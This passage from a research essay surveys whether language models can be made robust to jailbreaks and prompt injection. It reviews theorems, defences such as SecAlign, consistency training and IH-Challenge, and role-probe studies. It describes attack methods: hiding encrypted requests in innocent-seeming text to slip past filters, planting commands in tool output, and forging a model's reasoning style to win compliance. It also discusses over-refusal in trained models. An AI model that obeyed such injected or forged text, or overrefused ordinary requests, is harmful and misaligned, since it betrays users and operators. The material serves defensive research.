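The paper's experiment gives some support to the first possibility. Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so the researchers trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and used it as a substitute. They then prompted the original model with text sampled from the copy. The original model behaved worse as the prompt grew, with an estimated turning point at about three sentences, and a standard aligning prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. This matches the predicted pattern quite well. But the experiment covers only one family of 2023 models, and being disagreeable is a much milder failure than the ones developers train hardest against.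 Wolf and colleagues leave it to future work to establish how well the mixture describes actual models.

The argument also fits jailbreaks better than injections. The scoring function rates a sentence without regard to who asked for it. That works for abuse, but whether a command to upload a file is acceptable depends on who gave it. An injection can therefore work without bringing out a badly behaved author, because the model may be being as helpful as possible to the wrong person.

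Where the assumptions hold, the result refutes perfect resistance. It also bears on resistance within a budget, because the attacker needs only a few sentences and can get them by sampling from a badly behaved model. Wolf and colleagues prove that, with one further assumption, most sufficiently long samples from P₋ work. They also note that a better-aligned model takes a longer prompt to break, so limiting prompt length could in theory protect it. The theorem still allows bad behavior to be rare on ordinary prompts. In the example above, the bad component's share is one in 66 million before the attacker starts writing.

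As a remedy, Wolf and colleagues proposed controlling the model while it runs, for instance by adding vectors to its hidden states. They described this approach as promising but still at an early stage. Their theorems assume a model with fixed weights that only a prompt can influence, so they do not cover it.

### Filters that cannot see the attack

An operator who doubts that training covers every phrasing might add a filter, a separate program that checks each prompt before it reaches the model and blocks the harmful ones. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no efficient filter can do this.

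The proof imagines a program that generates innocent prompts by making random choices among suitable next tokens. There are many innocent prompts, so the choices use up many random bits. An attacker can exploit them in the following way:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution of a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random bits.
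2. The attacker runs the generator of innocent prompts but feeds it these bits in place of random ones. The output reads like any other innocent prompt.
3. The filter reads the prompt. Unless it can solve the puzzle, it has almost no way to distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.
4. The model works backwards from the wording to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

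Here the attacker encodes a harmful request by choosing among possible harmless texts, whereas an ordinary rephrasing states the request in different words.

Ball and colleagues assume that a filter must use less computation than the model it protects. They use a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to set but slow to solve, so the model has enough time to solve it and the filter does not. To set one, the attacker picks two large primes p and q, multiplies them to get n, and picks a starting number r. The solution is the result of squaring r repeatedly, t times in all, keeping only the remainder after division by n at each step. The attacker knows p and q, so they can find the solution faster by first reducing the exponent 2ᵗ modulo (p − 1)(q − 1).

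For example, let n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. The solver starts from 2, squares ten times modulo 77 and gets 16. The attacker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so they can reduce the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 modulo 6 × 10 = 60, which leaves 4. Computing 2⁴ = 16 then takes only two squarings. In a real puzzle, t is enormous and n is far too large to factor by known methods.

### What the result implies for training

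The theorem shows that a certain kind of model can exist. For any given model, Ball and colleagues construct a modified version that reads hidden bits, solves puzzles and follows the instructions it finds. They admit that this version is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones, citing the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts through a flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical. This is a reason to be cautious about filters, but not to think that ordinary training would produce such a model.

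The result also concerns the filter, not the model's training. Once the constructed model has decrypted the request, it could refuse, but Ball and colleagues built it to comply. They conclude that judgment has to be part of the same system as intelligence, because a weaker outside program cannot supply it. This removes one possible substitute for alignment training and, if anything, strengthens the case for getting the training right.

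The theorem rules out both perfect resistance and resistance to attackers with a limited budget for a filtered system built around the constructed model, because the attack needs few resources and succeeds almost every time. It does not rule out a low failure rate on a stated distribution of prompts. On prompts from the innocent generator, the constructed model behaves exactly like the original except with a small probability, so a tester who draws prompts from that generator will usually find nothing wrong.

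One possible solution is a filter as capable as the model. Ball and colleagues discuss a proposal by Bengio and colleagues (2025) to guard powerful AI agents with a "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a guard must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues reply that an operator with a trustworthy system of equal ability would have no reason to run the untrusted one. This doesn't seem to follow, because an operator might want one model trained to be useful and another trained to be suspicious, and might be willing to pay for both. The reply does raise a fair question about how anyone would align the guard.

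Checking the model's output instead of its input does not fully solve the problem. Ball and colleagues prove that some models can produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This proof also uses an artificial construction, in which whether an output is harmful depends on the solution to a puzzle hidden inside it. It has little bearing on an assistant about to email a file of secrets to a stranger, since that harm is easy to recognise from the address.

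### Whether the cryptographic assumption still stands

The main proof assumes that nobody can solve the puzzle much faster than by squaring t times, unless they know the factors of n. Ball and colleagues note that this assumption has no formal proof. The main proof also assumes that factoring n is hard. RSA encryption relies on the same assumption, and confidence in RSA has fallen in 2026.

*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors of an 896-bit challenge number, which Weis found with Claude on 19 September. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, judged that ordinary, non-quantum computers still could not factor the 2,048-bit numbers in common use. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the accompanying guidance described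 none of its listed algorithms as broken and suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. Prince advised people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, two widely used kinds of cryptography.

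As of 5 December, nobody has publicly refuted the assumption, but relying on it would be unwise. If the undisclosed work gives a fast way to factor n, a filter could find p and q, use the attacker's shortcut and solve the puzzle almost as quickly as the attacker created it. The proof of the main theorem would then fail. A modest speed-up would do less damage, because the proof needs factoring to take more computation than the filter can do, and the attacker could respond by choosing larger primes.

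Some other time-lock puzzles replace factoring with a version of Learning With Errors, a lattice problem that cryptographers hope will withstand quantum computers. Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof would work with these puzzles, because it requires a puzzle that looks like random bits. Matishak and Martin quote Anthropic as saying that its own separate results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless say that the new findings do not affect the US post-quantum standards.

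Two variants of the theorem would still hold if RSA were broken, and they defeat filters that have far more computing time. In one, the model has a public key and attackers use it to encrypt their requests, which works with any secure public-key system. In the other, the model and the attacker share a secret. If the secret is long enough, they can hide one harmful request without any cryptographic assumption, because combining a message with secret, truly random bits makes it unreadable to everyone else. Hiding many requests with a short secret requires only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. However, the model must already be cooperating with the attacker, so the operator would need to replace the compromised model before addressing unseen phrasings.

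## The argument that resistance to rephrasing can be trained

People who train models to resist attacks accept that no training set can contain every phrasing of an attack, but they argue that a model can generalize from the phrasings it has seen. A model that learns to translate from a limited set of sentences can then translate sentences nobody had written before. They argue that a model can likewise learn that a command to upload a file is the same command in French, in base64 or at the end of a long story.

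Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, point out that a model may refuse a harmful request made plainly but comply when the user wraps it in fiction. Such a model already refuses the plain request and only needs to extend that behaviour to the disguised version. They conclude that developers should treat some alignment problems as consistency problems, without working out the best response to each prompt. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that training on simple conflicts between instructions brings improvements that "generalize to new attacks and new situations".

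*ToolHazard* (2026) tests this idea on a small scale. The researchers trained the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on three of six ways to wrap an injected command, then tested it on the other three, where it did almost as well as a copy trained on all six. This is real generalisation, but limited, since the same researchers had chosen all six wrappers in advance. The result is compatible with the finite-coverage lemma, which leaves open how often a model fails on phrasings outside its training set.

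### Training on the worst attack found

Resistance to rephrasing can be written down as an explicit training objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, did this for image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. An attacker can make such a program fail by changing each pixel so slightly that a person sees no difference. Their objective is

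min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

- θ stands for the model's weights, which training adjusts.
- x is an input and y is the right answer to it. E is the average over all such pairs in some distribution D.
- δ is a change that the attacker makes to the input. The attacker must choose it from a set S of allowed changes.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the right answer.

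The inner part, max_δ, describes the attacker, who looks for the allowed change that does the most damage to the current model. The outer part, min_θ, describes the developer, who looks for weights that keep that damage small. For a language model, x + δ is a phrasing of the attack, S is the set of phrasings available to the attacker, and y is the response the operator and user would want.

If the developer could reduce this quantity to almost zero, then on almost every example no allowed change would fool the model. That would be close to perfect resistance to the attacks in S. But nobody can compute the maximum exactly, because that would mean trying every allowed change. In practice, developers estimate it with a search program, and a weak search makes the model look more robust than it is.

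Training on a fixed list of attacks optimizes the model against only those attacks, instead of against the most effective attack among all possible phrasings. Suppose a developer collects a thousand attacks and trains until the model resists all of them. The loss is then close to zero, so further training on the list changes almost nothing, even if a million other phrasings still work. If the developer instead searches for attacks again on the updated model, the search can find one of those phrasings, which then becomes the next training example.

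### What happened with image classifiers

Mądry and colleagues compared training networks against a weak search for attacks with training them against a strong one. The weak search calculates once which way to shift each pixel and shifts them all by the same amount. When the allowed shift was large, networks trained on the resulting images learned to handle those images but had no resistance to the strong search, which takes many small steps. Networks trained against the strong search did much better. On a standard set of handwritten digits, one of these networks still classified 89.3% of attacked images correctly. On small colour photographs, the figure was 45.8%, compared with 87.3% for unaltered photographs.

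They also found that resistance needs a larger network. When they trained small networks against the strong search, the networks gave the same answer to every image. This is mildly encouraging, because language models are much larger.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, then examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference whose inventors had all claimed they could withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient, the signal a search uses to find which way to change the image. The networks could still make mistakes, but the standard search could no longer find them. Athalye and colleagues modified the search and broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. One of the other two, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on the photographs, and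 the new attacks did not contradict its inventors' claims.

Progress since then has been slow. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) predicts that accuracy on attacked photographs will level off near 90% however much computing power goes into training. People score about the same, because roughly a tenth of the attacked photographs no longer match their labels.

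That last finding matters for text, where S is much harder to define. With images, a developer can limit the change to each pixel and be fairly sure that the picture still shows a cat. No similar limit exists for a sentence, so a search that can freely reword a request will produce some "attacks" that are really different requests, ones the model ought to grant. The dispute over the jailbreak of Fable 5 was partly about what belongs in S.

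The difference between fixed and changing attacks also shows up in language models. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to use tools while an attacker planted commands in the tools' output. Their adaptive attacker was a language model that revised its commands after seeing how the assistant had responded to earlier ones.

| Training | Fixed attacks succeed | Adaptive attacks succeed |
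|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 41.3% |
| Against fixed attacks | 5.0% | 31.0% |
| Against an attacker that trains too | 4.4% | 25.8% |
| The same, then imitation of safe examples | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Training on fixed attacks prevented more than half of the fixed attacks that had previously succeeded, but only a quarter of the adaptive ones. Training the attacker alongside the model helped somewhat more. Most of the improvement came from the last stage, in which the trained attackers attacked two other models and Qwen learned to imitate the cases where those models finished the task safely. The share of adaptive cases in which the assistant completed the user's task without being compromised rose from 39.6% to 76.2%. The 0.2% figure should be read with some caution, because the test used the same attacker, with the same weights, against every version of the model, and that attacker had not been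 trained against the finished version.

Other researchers work on how to search for attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) adds a reward for variety so that the attacker doesn't settle on one strategy that works. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that supplies training attacks on a large scale.

### Teaching a preference against the injected command

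An older and cheaper method does without a search during training. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, build their training data out of a public collection of instructions and good answers, in the following way:

1. Take one sample with an instruction and some data. In their example, the instruction is to write a Python function for a task, and the data describes the task, which is to determine whether a number is prime.
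2. Take a second sample at random, such as the question whether dinosaurs exist, and add it to the end of the first sample's data. The result is the attacked input x.
3. Label the collection's answer to the first sample as the desired response, y₊. This is the Python function.
4. Label its answer to the second sample as the undesired response, y₋. This is the statement that dinosaurs are extinct.

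Nobody has to write an attack or judge a response, because the position of each instruction determines the right answer. In 90% of cases, the injected question is added to the data on its own. In the other 10%, it follows a fake answer to the first task, the trick Willison used against delimiters in 2023.

Chen and colleagues then apply direct preference optimisation, a common method of alignment training. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives to response y, and let π₀(y|x) be the probability given by a frozen copy from before this training. Write r₊ for the ratio π/π₀ on the desired response and r₋ for the ratio on the undesired one. The loss is

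−log σ( β(log r₊ − log r₋) ),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β, here 0.1, controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. At the start the two models are the same, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training leaves the desired response as likely as before and makes the undesired one e⁵⁰ times less likely. The expression inside σ is then 5 and the loss falls to 0.007.

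StruQ, an earlier method, only trained the model to make the desired response more likely. Chen and colleagues argue that this is too weak because a language model has so many possible responses that making one more likely has little effect on the probability of any particular wrong one. In their tests on Llama 7B, StruQ reduced the average log probability of the undesired response to −140, while SecAlign reduced it to −300.

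They write out the min-max objective but replace the maximum with simple attacks made before training begins, because the gradient-based search they considered takes more than half an hour per example. The trained models mostly resisted three optimised attacks run with full access to the weights, although the earlier results with image classifiers suggested that they would resist little beyond simple attacks. The strongest attack on Llama 3 8B Instruct succeeded in 97% of cases without a defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. On Mistral 7B Instruct the figures were 89%, 27% and 1%. The models' scores for general usefulness did not fall.

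Chen and colleagues took this as a hint that language models may be easier to secure than image classifiers. But the test was narrow, using 208 tasks and one injected command, to print a particular word. Later attacks were far more successful against a successor model, Meta-SecAlign. *SecPO* reports a success rate of up to 94.0% against that model, compared with 13.3% for the same attacks against its own model, which was trained on attacks found by a search.

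### Making the model behave as if the attack text were absent

Consistency training more directly targets Semantic-Faithful Control, Pant and colleagues' requirement that a model make the same decision on prompts with the same meaning. It measures how differently the model behaves on a pair of prompts and trains the model to reduce that difference.

The pair consists of a clean prompt and a wrapped prompt. For jailbreaks, the clean prompt is a plainly stated harmful request, and the wrapped prompt rephrases that request so that the model complies. For injections, the clean prompt is an ordinary task, and the wrapped prompt is the same task with an injected command in its data. In both cases, the model should respond to the wrapped prompt as it would to the clean one.

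Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, compare two ways to enforce this. The output-level variant records what the model writes in response to the clean prompt, including its reasoning, and trains it to write the same after the wrapped prompt. If y is the recorded text, the loss is

−log p_θ(y | wrapped).

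The activation-level variant ignores the response and compares hidden states. Its loss is

Σ_ℓ Σ_t ‖h_θ(wrapped)[ℓ, t] − h₀(clean)[ℓ, t]‖².

Here h[ℓ, t] is the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t, and h₀ comes from a frozen copy of the original model. The sum covers every layer, but only the positions of the identical tokens at the end of both prompts. There are usually about six, mainly the markers that close the user's message and open the assistant's. Matching these states does not guarantee the same response, because the model can still attend to the attack text while it writes. Whether it is enough in practice has to be tested.

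Shah and colleagues tested both variants on five open-weight reasoning models. For each defended model, they trained a new attacker by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and makes the successful kinds more likely. They counted an injection as successful if any of eight attempts on a task worked, and a jailbreak as successful if any of forty attempts on a harmful request worked.

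| Model | Injection: no defence | Output-level | Activation-level | Jailbreak: no defence | Output-level | Activation-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 80.6% | 63.0% | 100% | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3% | 94.4% | 59.3% | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.9% | 42.6% | 49.5% | 97% | 15% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 57.4% | 37.0% | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100% | 98.1% | 96.3% | 88% | 57% | 33% |

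The jailbreak results are striking, given that each model trained on only about a hundred pairs. The injection results are much worse. The same defences looked excellent on fixed injection tests, and in one test the activation-level variant cut the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B from 64.8% to 0.7%. But an attacker trained against that defended model still succeeded on 59.3% of tasks.

A further experiment suggests why the activation-level variant did better on jailbreaks. Shah and colleagues replaced the defended model's reasoning with reasoning that had led the undefended model to comply. Models with output-level training often complied too, apparently because they had learned to refuse only at the end of a particular kind of reasoning. Models with activation-level training refused at least 98% of the time. Their training acts on the states just before the reasoning begins, so the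 decision to refuse seems to be made before the model starts to reason.

Irpan and colleagues had found the opposite ranking. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning switched off, the output-level variant reduced jailbreak success on one test from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over two tests, jailbreaks succeeded 5.7% of the time with the output-level variant and 38.1% with the activation-level variant. But the model also answered fewer harmless requests that look harmful, 75.5% with the output-level variant compared with 88.3% with the activation-level variant. Which variant is better therefore seems to depend on whether the model reasons before answering, and perhaps on details of the training.

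Shah and colleagues' models also lost accuracy on clean tasks. The activation-level defence against injections lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 88.8% to 72.1%. The output-level defence lowered Phi-4-reasoning's from 69.6% to 6.7%, which makes its lower injection rate in the table much less impressive.

Consistency training also can help only if the model already refuses the plain request. Otherwise, as Irpan and colleagues acknowledge, the model will learn to comply with every version of that request. They therefore trained only on prompts that the model refused when asked directly.

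### Tasks that a program can grade

*IH-Challenge* (2026) comes closest to the min-max objective on a commercial model. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini to follow the instruction hierarchy, with new attacks at every step. They designed the training mostly to address three ways in which it can go wrong.

A model may break a rule because the rule is hard to follow. If a system message demands an essay of exactly 4,000 words, failing to write one doesn't show whom the model obeys. IH-Challenge therefore uses easy tasks. A typical system message requires the output to be valid JSON, a common data format, or forbids the model to reveal a PIN.

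Another problem is that developers often use a second language model to score responses, and this judge may be wrong. The model in training can learn to get high scores from it without behaving well. Guo and colleagues avoid this by using only rules that a short Python program can check, no matter what the attacker writes. This restriction excludes ordinary jailbreaks, because no simple program can determine whether an answer is harmful.

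A model can learn the shortcut of refusing whenever it sees the word "password". It will never leak a password, but it will be useless to anyone with a legitimate question about passwords. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues included tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden. For example, the system message may contain a password and a note that it isn't confidential, and the model loses reward if it refuses to repeat the password.

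Each training step runs as follows:

1. An attacker model, with its own safety training removed, receives the high-priority instruction and the goal of getting it violated.
2. The attacker writes a lower-priority message. Software inserts the message into the conversation, runs the current version of the model in training, and reports whether the response passed the check.
3. The attacker revises the message and tries again until it stops or uses up its allowance of attempts.
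4. The model in training responds several times to the final message. The program grades each response, and an update makes the passing ones more likely.

The attacker's weights stay fixed throughout, but its attacks still get harder, because it has to get past a model that keeps improving.

Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, but the gains were uneven. The score rose from 84% to 95% on conflicts between system and user messages, which people had written while attacking earlier OpenAI models, but stayed at 86% on conflicts between system and developer messages. Resistance rose from 44% to 100% in an internal test with fixed injections against an assistant that uses tools, and from 88% to 91% on a public injection test.

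The best evidence of generalisation comes from safety tests. Guo and colleagues put a safety policy in the system message and gave the model difficult requests of the kind that ChatGPT users make. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model became more helpful on the same requests, although its training contained rules about JSON and PINs and no harmful requests to refuse. The model evidently applied what it had learned about obeying the higher-ranking message to messages of a quite different kind.

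Leaving out the tasks that punish over-refusal raised the model's robustness score slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but lowered its score on over-refusal tests from 95.0% to 83.1% and its helpfulness on safety-sensitive requests from 77.3% to 61.3%. A developer who compared only robustness scores would have chosen the worse model. Even with the full training, the share of ordinary conversations in which GPT-5-Mini's answers beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%, though its scores in science and mathematics held up.

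Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models by hand and revise their attacks as they went. The bounty for each combination of model and task type was usually $510, shared among those who succeeded. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained one (52 compared with 33). The tasks were of the same types as in training, so the experiment tested only whether the trained model resists new attacks in familiar situations.

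### What a clean test would show

Suppose a model trained in one of these ways faces 3,000 attacks and resists every one. If the trials are independent and the model fails each with probability p, the probability that it resists them all is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is just under 0.1% and is smaller for any higher p, so a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, n trials without a failure give an upper bound of roughly 3/n at the same confidence level.

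The bound holds only for attacks drawn in the same way as the 3,000. If they were all in English, it doesn't cover attacks in base64. The attacks must also be independent. If the 3,000 are a hundred ideas with thirty trivial variations each, the model may treat all thirty alike. The test then gives little more evidence than a hundred trials would, and the bound is about 3%.

A tester can apply the same arithmetic to whole campaigns, where one trial is a particular attacker making forty attempts at a randomly chosen task. If every campaign fails, the result gives an upper bound on how often that attacker would succeed within forty attempts, which is closer to what an operator wants to know. Shah and colleagues' result for jailbreaks of Qwen3-8B has this form. The attacker failed on all hundred harmful requests, so they give a 95% interval for its success rate that extends to 4%. A different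 attacker with the same forty attempts could still succeed more often.

Critics can object that training against attacks comes with no guarantee, but proponents can reply that no learned skill does. Nobody has proved that a translation model will translate the next sentence correctly, or that an experienced pilot will land the next plane, and people rely on both because their measured failure rates are low. If the lack of a proof were enough to reject training against attacks, it would also rule out nearly everything else that models and people learn.

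I think this reply answers the demand for a proof but not Willison's worry about an attacker who keeps trying. Translation errors are tolerable partly because nobody chooses sentences to cause them, whereas an attacker chooses wording to make the model fail. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one way through, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A skill used against opponents, such as chess, is a better comparison than translation. A chess player has no guarantee of winning either, but the way to judge one is to have them play the strongest available opponent, with time for that opponent to prepare.

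Guo and colleagues froze the trained model and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate started low and rose as it trained, though more slowly when a second model checked the responses for violations. They suggest training the attacker and the defender at the same time, with more computing power for both, but suspect this will work only on tasks that a program can grade.

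## Whether models recognise the source of a text or only familiar attacks

A low attack success rate doesn't show why a model resists. Ye and colleagues consider two possible explanations, taken from Wang and colleagues' *The illusion of role separation* (2025). The first, role perception, is that the model ignores a command because it recognises that the command came from a web page, which has no authority. The second, attack memorisation, is that the model refuses because the command resembles attacks from its training, such as requests to upload a file of secrets. An attacker can disguise a familiar attack by rephrasing it, but the text still comes from the same source.

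One way to distinguish the explanations is to put the same command in two places. Let x be a phrasing of a command that the user is entitled to give, and let

g(x) = Pr[model obeys x in the user's message] − Pr[model obeys x in tool output].

A model that decides by the source of a text has g(x) near 1 for every phrasing. A model that only matches patterns treats x the same in both places, refusing it if it is familiar and obeying it if it is not, so g(x) is near 0. Most attack tests measure only the second probability, so they cannot distinguish the two models. Edelman and colleagues measured both probabilities in an AgentDojo test with forged user turns, and the gap between them was close to zero for three of the four frontier models.

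The explanation also matters to users, because a model that protects itself by distrusting every upload request will also obstruct a user who wants a backup. Ye and colleagues object that this moves control from the person giving orders to the model's own judgement of what is allowed.

### Probes for roles

To find out how models represent the source of a text, Ye and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a hidden state. For each model, they took 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapped every passage in the tags of each role in turn (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool). Because the wording was the same in every copy, the probes could learn only from the effect of the tags. Real conversations would have made poor training data because text in user tags usually also reads like something a user would write. The researchers left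 out the hidden states of the tags themselves and added filler text so that a passage's position would not reveal its role.

For a token with hidden state h, the probe gives role r the probability

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s),

where the vectors w and the numbers b are what the probe learns. The probability for the user role is the token's "Userness", and the one for reasoning (or chain of thought) is its "CoTness". They are called the user score and the reasoning score below.

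The researchers then ran the probe on a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. The model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85% with the correct tags and 83% with all tags removed. When the whole conversation was placed inside user tags, the reasoning still scored 85%, and its user score was only 2%. Although the probe was trained to detect tags, it was responding to the way the text was written.

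These three figures come from one conversation with one model, gpt-oss-20b, which Ye and colleagues note in a later write-up separates its roles unusually well. In many other models, a linear probe has more trouble identifying reasoning. The evidence on user text is broader, covering 200 conversations and four open-weight models. Ye and colleagues kept the messages that people had written and had each model write its own replies. They then scored the user messages under the correct tags and under tool tags, which surround a user-like command when it reaches an assistant through a web page.

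| Model | User score, user tags | User score, tool tags | Tool score, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tags had some effect, since the tool score was at most 5.3% under user tags, but the writing style mattered far more. The tags had even less effect on text in the assistant's style, which kept an assistant score of 85% to 98% under tool tags.

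Models seem to identify system text by its position, much as they identify other roles by style. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, scrambled the order of the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, correctly tagged, 100 tokens in. The prompt's system score was about 5%, while untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100%. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that a model fine-tuned to separate roles can learn a shortcut instead. If system text always comes early in the training examples, or a role always goes with the same kind of task, the model can do well by learning the position or the task without learning the role.

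### Imitated reasoning

If models identify the source of a text by its style, they should treat text that imitates a trusted role as if it came from that role. Ye and colleagues tested this by adding forged reasoning to user messages that each contained one of 313 harmful requests. The forged passage imitated the style of a model's own reasoning and concluded that the request was allowed. The six OpenAI models they tested complied with at most 4% of the plain requests and standard jailbreaks. With forged reasoning, the average compliance rate was 60%. The rate was above 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models and between 17% and 52% for the GPT-5 models.

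Forgeries that justified compliance with an absurd condition, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, almost as often as plausible ones (63%). This suggests that the models weren't evaluating the forged text as someone else's claim.

The forgeries' success depended heavily on their style. The researchers had another language model rewrite each forgery in normal prose, keeping the argument but removing the wording and syntax typical of the target's reasoning, and success fell from 61% to 10%. Changing only the syntax reduced it to 26%, and replacing a single two-word phrase reduced it to 42%.

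The probe scores changed in the same direction. On gpt-oss-20b, the forgeries averaged a reasoning score of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning and 29% for the rewritten versions. When the researchers sorted all 626 attempts by this score, the attack succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 90% in the highest. The probe scores the input before the model writes anything, so the score is a prediction.

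Ye and colleagues then tested ordinary injections, again with gpt-oss-20b, using a web page that contained a command to upload a file of secrets. They kept the command the same but surrounded it with 212 different templates. Some stated in plain words who was speaking, some borrowed the chat markers of other models, and some gave no hint of a role. Over 1,000 trials, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% in the group with the highest.

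In a regression that controlled for the role each template declared, an increase of ten percentage points in the user score multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. So the score doesn't predict success only because templates naming the user are better attacks and also raise the score. But those templates also did better than their scores alone would predict, so the score doesn't capture everything that made them work.

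Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, found a similar association in two other open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They adapted the role probes to score how much untrusted text resembled system text, and compared the scores of attacks with those of 1,000 harmless inputs. They reported AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is chance. On Qwen, AUROC was 0.82 for attacks that succeeded and 0.63 for attacks that failed. On Gemma, the difference was small (0.80 versus 0.76).

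### What the probes leave open

Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's hidden states. Their probes can't establish this, because nothing in their training taught them to ignore style. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state records only the tag, while another increases with either the tag or the style. On neutral web text both coordinates track the tag, so the probe will use both. On text whose style conflicts with its tag, the mixed coordinate can push the score toward the imitated role even though the other coordinate still records the true one. The probe would then report confusion in a model that had kept an accurate record of the source. (A footnote in the paper grants that tags and style are the same feature only "up to overlapping linear projections".)

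There is some evidence that models keep a record of a text's source. Zverev and colleagues trained probes to distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens, using prompts designed so that individual words would not reveal which was which. The probes did this reliably after several layers in an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, and they also succeeded in the base model, which had no instruction tuning. So a model can contain this information without having been trained to act on it. It is harder to tell whether the model's behaviour depends on it.

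The behavioural results show that style affects whether an attack succeeds, but not that it does so by changing the role the model assigns to the text. Rewriting a forgery changes its syntax, vocabulary and tone together, and any of these might affect both the probe score and the chance of compliance without one causing the other. For instance, a model might have learned to act on terse statements of policy wherever they occur.

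A model can also detect an attack and still fail to resist it. Gupta and Tembey report a finding by Dong and colleagues (2026) on 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B encountered an injection and a probe flagged it. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk and still took a non-defensive action. This resembles pnote.eu's anecdote about the pirate joke. Recognising the source correctly may therefore be necessary for robust resistance but not enough.

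Gupta and Tembey's other results offer some support for the memorisation account. One of their detectors, PIShield, uses a probe trained to recognise that a prompt contains an injection. It detected failed attacks better than successful ones, with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.64 on Qwen and 0.98 and 0.82 on Gemma. A detector based on how much the model attends to the untrusted text showed the opposite pattern, with 0.69 for failed attacks and 0.95 for successful ones on Qwen. If models resist text that looks like an attack, conspicuous injections should fail, as they did here, whereas how conspicuous an injection is shouldn't matter much if models resist text because of its source.

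The successful and failed attacks also differed in wording, length and type, which confounds the comparison. The researchers made 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma by strengthening failed ones with the same method, so a detector may partly be responding to what that method added.

Ye and colleagues also infer too quickly from the failure of role perception that current defences are memorised. A model can resist an attack by comparing the command with the task it was given. For example, summarising a page never requires uploading a file. A model could learn a general form of this rule that applies to commands it has never seen, and it would then resist many rephrasings even if it misidentified their source. In ToolHazard, training on three ways of wrapping a command helped against three others. Memorisation of individual attacks can't easily explain this, though the result doesn't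 show which general rule the model had learned.

### From current models to future training

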